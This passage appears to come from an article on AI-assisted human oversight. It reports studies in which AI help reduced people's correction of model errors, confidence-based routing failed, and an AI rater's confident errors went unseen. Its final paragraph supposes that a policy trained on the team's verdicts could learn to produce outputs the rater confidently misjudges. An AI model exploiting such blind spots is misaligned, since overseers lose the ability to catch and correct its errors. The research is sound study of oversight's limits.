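Help from AI removed much of that independence. One assistant showed people three possible answers with reasons, in random order. On questions Sonnet got wrong on its own, the panels' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. Another assistant split each question into smaller ones, most of which Gemini had already filled in. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with this help, at 64.5%, but accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have approved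 this second assistant, even though people using it corrected two-fifths fewer of Gemini's errors. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not explain all of the difference. The assistants also had no web search, unlike Jain and colleagues' AI rater.

Deciding whether to trust the person or the model was just as hard. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when the researchers chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the teams scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below their better member alone. The models in the later study were less reliable at indicating when they were likely to be wrong than Jain and colleagues' AI rater, which did so fairly well. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet had stated higher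 confidence in the right one about 73% of the time.

Sending people only the doubtful cases also leaves the AI rater's confident errors uncorrected. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the rater made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences it was confident about, which no person saw. A policy trained on the team's verdicts could learn to produce more sentences that the rater confidently misjudges, and no human judge would see them.
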